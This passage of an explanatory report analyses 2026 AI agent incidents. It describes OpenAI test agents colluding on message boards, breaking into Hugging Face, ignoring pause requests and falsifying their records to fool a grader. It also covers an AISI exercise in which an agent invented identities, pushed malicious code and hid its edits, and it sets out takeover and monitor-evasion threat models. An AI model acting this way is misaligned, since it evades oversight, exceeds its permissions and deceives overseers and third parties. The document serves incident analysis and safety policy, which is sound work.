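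OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to look up solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they thought the grader would also read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grader. The two motives overlapped. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, according to a classification that the investigators had no time to check in detail. Both organisations agree that the agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the agents' records for cheating, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks days earlier.

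Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Unlike the harm from Mythos 5, the break-in was deliberate in the sense defined in the first section. The agents broke into another company's systems to get information, and they looked for new routes when one failed. Strictly speaking, the machine analogy doesn't cover the break-in. The outage on 4 July was an accident, since the agents gained nothing by it. Nobody at OpenAI intended either event, and a safety engineer could still ask how the company came to leave its agents able to do this, as they would at a factory where operators kept tying down the buttons.

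METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove confidential details. The records were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

One of them, Ajeya Cotra, gave her own interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and tried to steal the answers. Instead, she found a large group whose members risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and who worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained such falsifications, though those the investigators noticed were small experiments. Cotra thinks the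 incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She also warns that future agents could hide their actions better, so people may not get another warning this clear.

The opposing view is that this was a normal accident, a product of how the system was put together. OpenAI's technical report comes close to this view. It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. In a comment under Cotra's essay, a reader questions the term "rogue agency" and offers the simpler explanation that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may be useful to a system that tries very hard to finish its task.

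The two sides disagree more about what the incident predicts than about what happened. Cotra's "halfway" isn't based on any scale, and the agents falsified records to fool an automatic grader, hardly ever reasoning about how to escape human notice. She believes they could easily have tried to fool people instead, but nothing in the records tests that. On the other hand, OpenAI's own measurements show the behaviour growing during training, and a rare coincidence shouldn't build up for months.

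### Five readings of one attack

Supporters of ordinary safety engineering can point to safeguards that OpenAI had but didn't use. Its monitors weren't running, and the models weren't under the instructions and controls that apply to customers' agents. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and harness could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that known precautions would have prevented the attack. The remedies are also familiar: removing unsolvable tasks, not giving agents a shared service, and turning on the monitors.

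This reading explains little about why so many agents kept looking for a gap, and it makes the hazard look more obvious than it was. OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, but they got through it by combining previously unknown weaknesses. A designer listing the ways one agent could fail would probably not have included hundreds of agents forming a team.

Perrow's theory explains that part better. The impossible tasks, the long runs and the shared service were each tolerable alone, and the people in charge misunderstood the situation, as his theory predicts. The number of agents mattered too. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board. The probability that at least one of 20,000 does so is

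1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The other agents only had to find the main board, and three hours after the first message there, 53 agents were posting on it. So behaviour that testers would hardly ever see in a single agent can become almost certain in a large group.

But Perrow denied that Chernobyl was a true system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The warnings of May and June make it doubtful that this case was one, for the same reason. His theory also takes a system's connections as given, whereas these agents built the most important ones themselves. The theory implies that systems need more slack, for example by running fewer agents at once and waiting longer before restarting after an unexplained failure, but this would slow down every test, including the harmless ones.

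Leveson would focus on what each controller believed. The agents had false beliefs about the grader, and the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the agents' message board. That information existed elsewhere in the company but didn't reach them. A map of who could command whom would also have omitted one agent's ability to direct another, which turned out to matter. In one case, an agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

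Under system safety, the remedy therefore includes changes to reporting and authority as well as to software. OpenAI has adopted some of these changes. It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run, and for the most severe alerts it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alert might have led to a different outcome under that rule if someone had classed it as severe. This reading doesn't explain where the agents' persistence came from, and it benefits from hindsight.

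The hot mess theory fits some of the details well. The agents worked for days to fool a check that didn't exist. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and in some cases crashed themselves. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board, which resembles the link between long reasoning and erratic errors.

The theory fits the overall result badly. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board joined the attack. If these were repeated attempts at one task, the share of error that comes from variation between attempts, called error-incoherence, would be at most about 0.1, which means highly consistent behaviour. They weren't independent attempts, because the agents read the same messages, but that is also a problem for the theory, since erratic agents can become consistent by copying each other. Some work also outlasted the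 agent that began it. The founder of the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, which then assigned tasks to many others. The theory implies that shorter runs and independent repetition would help, but repetition helps only if the agents can't communicate.

The remaining reading, that learning systems break the analogy with ordinary machines, best explains why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI thinks that training models to work in authorised teams taught them to look for partners elsewhere. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. Ignoring a near miss with a press does not make the press more dangerous. The May warnings, however, were a missed chance to intervene, and each week of delay also gave training more opportunity to reinforce the behaviour.

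Anthropic's experiments support this reading. In a simulation of the attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. This is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in the original records, though the simulation was simple and the model came from a different company. The recommended fix is to remove training tasks that reward cheating and to reward agents that report a broken task or stop, and OpenAI is now doing both.

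Training can't be the whole explanation, however, if ordinary instructions and a different harness reduce the behaviour so much. It also doesn't explain why staff let the June test continue. Investigators could better estimate how much each cause contributed by rerunning the test with one change at a time, such as solvable tasks, shorter runs or no shared service. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and blocked access to it, which was a sensible precaution but meant that METR couldn't question or rerun the best source of evidence.

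### What reaches the record

Most incidents leave much thinner evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index (2025) counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The increase could mean more failures, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it. Such a database is useful for finding similar cases and for showing that a type of harm has occurred, but much less useful for establishing causes. For example, an entry based on Anthropic's July post would have recorded a missing barrier and nothing about biased reasoning.

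Before either case became public, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) also argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports usually lack the information needed to explain what an agent did, such as its written reasoning. Drawing on system safety, they sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, contextual factors from its surroundings, and cognitive factors from how it understood and carried out the task. In the Hugging Face attack, training that rewarded cheating was a system factor, the unsolvable tasks were a contextual factor, and the false belief about the grader was a cognitive factor.

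The framework doesn't show how much each factor contributed, but it lists what investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Anthropic's diagnosis of the first three incidents changed between July and September, although both versions drew on the same runs. Much of the difference came from being able to run the models again, which shows why access matters as much as logs. For the PocketOS deletion, the public has little more than the accounts of the companies involved.

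An incident can be investigated only if somebody notices it. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had detected anything. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether companies that haven't searched have had similar incidents.

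Disclosed cases may also give a distorted picture of causes. Suppose that 100 incidents involve an agent that gets out through an open connection, and another 100 involve an agent that quietly does the wrong thing with access it is supposed to have. If network alarms and outside victims reveal half of the first kind, and only 5 per cent of the second kind are discovered, the record will contain 50 cases of the first and 5 of the second. Readers would conclude that open connections caused 91 per cent of incidents, when they caused half.

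Both cases in this section also came from tests in which people told a model to attack something and switched off its usual safeguards. They are good evidence of how such failures can happen but poor evidence of how often agents fail in an office or a hospital. To estimate that rate, investigators would have to examine a random sample of ordinary runs, including the many that nobody complained about.

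## Can society learn from small accidents in time?

Ordinary machines became safe because people learned from accidents. When a boiler burst or an aircraft crashed, investigators looked for the cause and engineers corrected it. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they test agents after the break-ins of 2026. Some people expect harm from AI to grow gradually enough for society to learn from each accident before a worse one happens. Others think the first severe failure could leave nobody able to learn from it.

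### Trial and error in the air

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a technology until someone has shown that it is safe. Nobody can foresee every danger, so this rule mostly stops people from discovering dangers, and it keeps older and often more dangerous technology in use. Wildavsky preferred many small trials from which people could recover. He accepted that people should guard in advance against dangers they could predict and knew how to deal with, but he thought they seldom knew that much.

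Commercial aviation is the best evidence for his view. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated the worldwide risk of death for a passenger boarding a flight.

| Period | Passengers boarding for each one killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. Many of the safety improvements came directly from crash investigations, though better engines and navigation would have saved lives even if nobody had studied a crash.

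The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how much it can take to find the cause of an accident. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. Engineers modified the other Comets to deal with every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another broke up. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window because repeated stress had weakened the metal.

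Four conditions made this possible. The harm was limited to the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, so everyone else could carry on. Investigators could reproduce the failure in a tank. They worked independently of the manufacturer, which had reasons to prefer some answers to others. The design also stayed the same long enough for a lesson from one Comet to apply to the rest.

Airlines also had to share what they learned. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots to report such near misses, and it has received more than two million reports.

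Even in aviation, people sometimes learn too slowly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US regulator estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. A second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first.

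### Heinrich's ratio and Texas City

Learning from small accidents works best if they have the same causes as large ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

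Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, reviewed Heinrich's work and reported that nobody could find the original data, and that Heinrich had changed his description of what the ratio covered between editions. Manuele also cited insurance figures in which cheap claims had fallen much faster than expensive ones. If the ratio held, both would have fallen in proportion. Heinrich's idea is more plausible for a single hazard. A near miss with a closing die is good evidence that the die may later injure someone's hand, but a fall in the number of cut fingers is very little evidence of whether a boiler will burst.

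BP made this mistake on a large scale at its Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for hours without letting any out. A gauge that could measure only the bottom of the tower showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held about 158. The liquid overflowed, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the site's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. A separate panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its chemical processes were safe. Earlier incidents were better warnings, but BP had not properly investigated them. Liquid had risen too high in the tower during most previous start-ups, and the unit's vent had released flammable material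 eight times since 1994.

An invented example shows how an injury rate can mislead. Suppose falls and cuts at a refinery kill one worker every ten years on average, and an explosion that kills 15 happens once in 50 years. The expected number of deaths is

0.1 + 15/50 = 0.4 a year.

If the managers prevent 90 per cent of the falls and cuts, the first term drops to 0.01 and the total to 0.31. Recorded injuries then fall by almost 90 per cent, but expected deaths fall by less than a quarter.

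An AI company could make the same error by counting wrong answers. These are frequent and easy to measure, but an agent that answers more accurately isn't necessarily less likely to use a stray credential. The small events worth counting are those that could have led to a large accident, such as an agent's attempt to exceed its permissions, even if a safeguard stopped it.

### Ten runs out of 122

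The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published an unusually candid account of such events in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

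In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Although the deception was deliberate, an organisation can still learn from it as it would from a near miss.

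The figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often agents misbehave elsewhere, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the intended solution look impossible. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

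AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise as it ran, so AISI found the problem only when a general security alarm detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI had a good record with earlier models and had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with them. That record became misleading as models improved, and AISI did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

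### How AI compares with the Comet

So far, the harm has been limited. But unlike a crashing airliner, a faulty model can cause harm in many places at once, because thousands of companies can be using it. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, it could have reached anyone who installed the software. AISI judged that several cases narrowly avoided worse harm, and that they did so because people were vigilant rather than because of a technical barrier.

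An AI failure is in one way easier to repeat than a crash, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model and rerun it thousands of times, as Anthropic did. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, reports that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Investigators therefore need many reruns, since a single one proves little.

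Independent investigation is the weakest point. The companies run most inquiries themselves, and METR worked at OpenAI on terms it had agreed with the company. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own case. No country has an AI equivalent of an air accident board, which can seize evidence and has no products or rules of its own to defend.

Designs also change faster than people find out what went wrong. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, lists some of the delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Leading companies can release a new model in that time. Investigators may then be explaining a fault in a model that few people still use, although its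 successor may have inherited it.

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices that address several of these weaknesses, according to a summary in the National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. (The official term is "SI control incident", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking count as instructed, so the category excludes hijacked agents. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

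The agencies advise companies to preserve the model, its surroundings and its logs, including actions that a guard rejected. Before restarting, a company should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the company should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. This last recommendation has no counterpart in aviation, because an aircraft like the Comet does not learn from being repaired.

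### What companies must report

The American practices are voluntary, but the European Union and California have made some reporting compulsory.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What they must report | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Critical safety incidents |
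| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

The European reporting duty has applied since August 2025. *Recital 115* in the AI Act's preamble covers serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so a failure during testing can count. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they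 had had and what they had changed. The separate reporting rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring or policing, will not apply until December 2027.

Both laws cover disasters much better than near misses. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two involve death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

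The agent in the British exercise deceived a stranger, but nobody was hurt, so its conduct probably wouldn't qualify. The European definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

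California also keeps the reports confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, which may reveal trends but would be a slow way to warn another company about a particular fault. United's warning needed to reach TWA within six weeks. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record that companies and countries could exchange. The record would state the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people stopped it and what harm it did, and would separate the agent's actions from guesses about its intentions.

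### Gradual harm or one chance

People who expect harm to grow gradually can point to the events of 2026. The break-ins did limited damage, and within three months of the Hugging Face attack the companies had published detailed accounts and the American agencies had issued advice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done well at minor tasks, which would keep early mistakes small. Wildavsky would add that stopping the trials also harms people, such as patients who never get a better diagnosis.

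The argument depends on how fast the possible harm grows compared with how fast people learn. Suppose the worst accident an agent could cause becomes ten times as bad each year. If people take six months to find, understand and correct a fault, the next accident could be about three times as bad as the last (√10 ≈ 3.2). If they take two years, it could be a hundred times as bad. Faster reporting therefore helps even if nobody can slow the technology down.

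Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of practice will be enough. They argue that engineers can study AI only while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but the lessons have to hold for AI that is strong enough to do so. If the lessons failed their first real test, nobody could correct the mistake, much as engineers can't bring back a space probe to repair it. Wildavsky's method doesn't answer this argument, because it assumes that somebody survives the error.

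Their argument that society gets only a single chance is strongest for a system that behaves well until it can win, which would be deliberate harm and outside the machine analogy. An accident could also be too large to recover from, for instance if many power grids and hospitals depended on one model and it failed everywhere at once. But companies can avoid that by not relying on a single model, and smaller failures of shared software would probably come first. The argument is therefore weaker for accidents, though it still supports keeping AI out of places where one error would be irreversible.

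*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends preparing emergency plans for AI that human oversight fails to constrain. Such plans would be worthwhile whether or not society can learn from small accidents in time, unless the first severe failure left nobody able to carry them out.

The gradual view would gain support if each serious incident had been preceded by smaller ones with the same cause, if corrections developed on one model kept working on the next, and if companies found failures sooner relative to the time between releases. Anthropic's finding that two newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 modestly supports this view.

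A severe failure without recognisable warning signs would be evidence against the view that society can learn from small accidents in time. So would a corrected behaviour that returned in a stronger model in a form that monitors missed. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, a fall in recorded incidents could mean either that agents had become safer or that people had stopped noticing failures.
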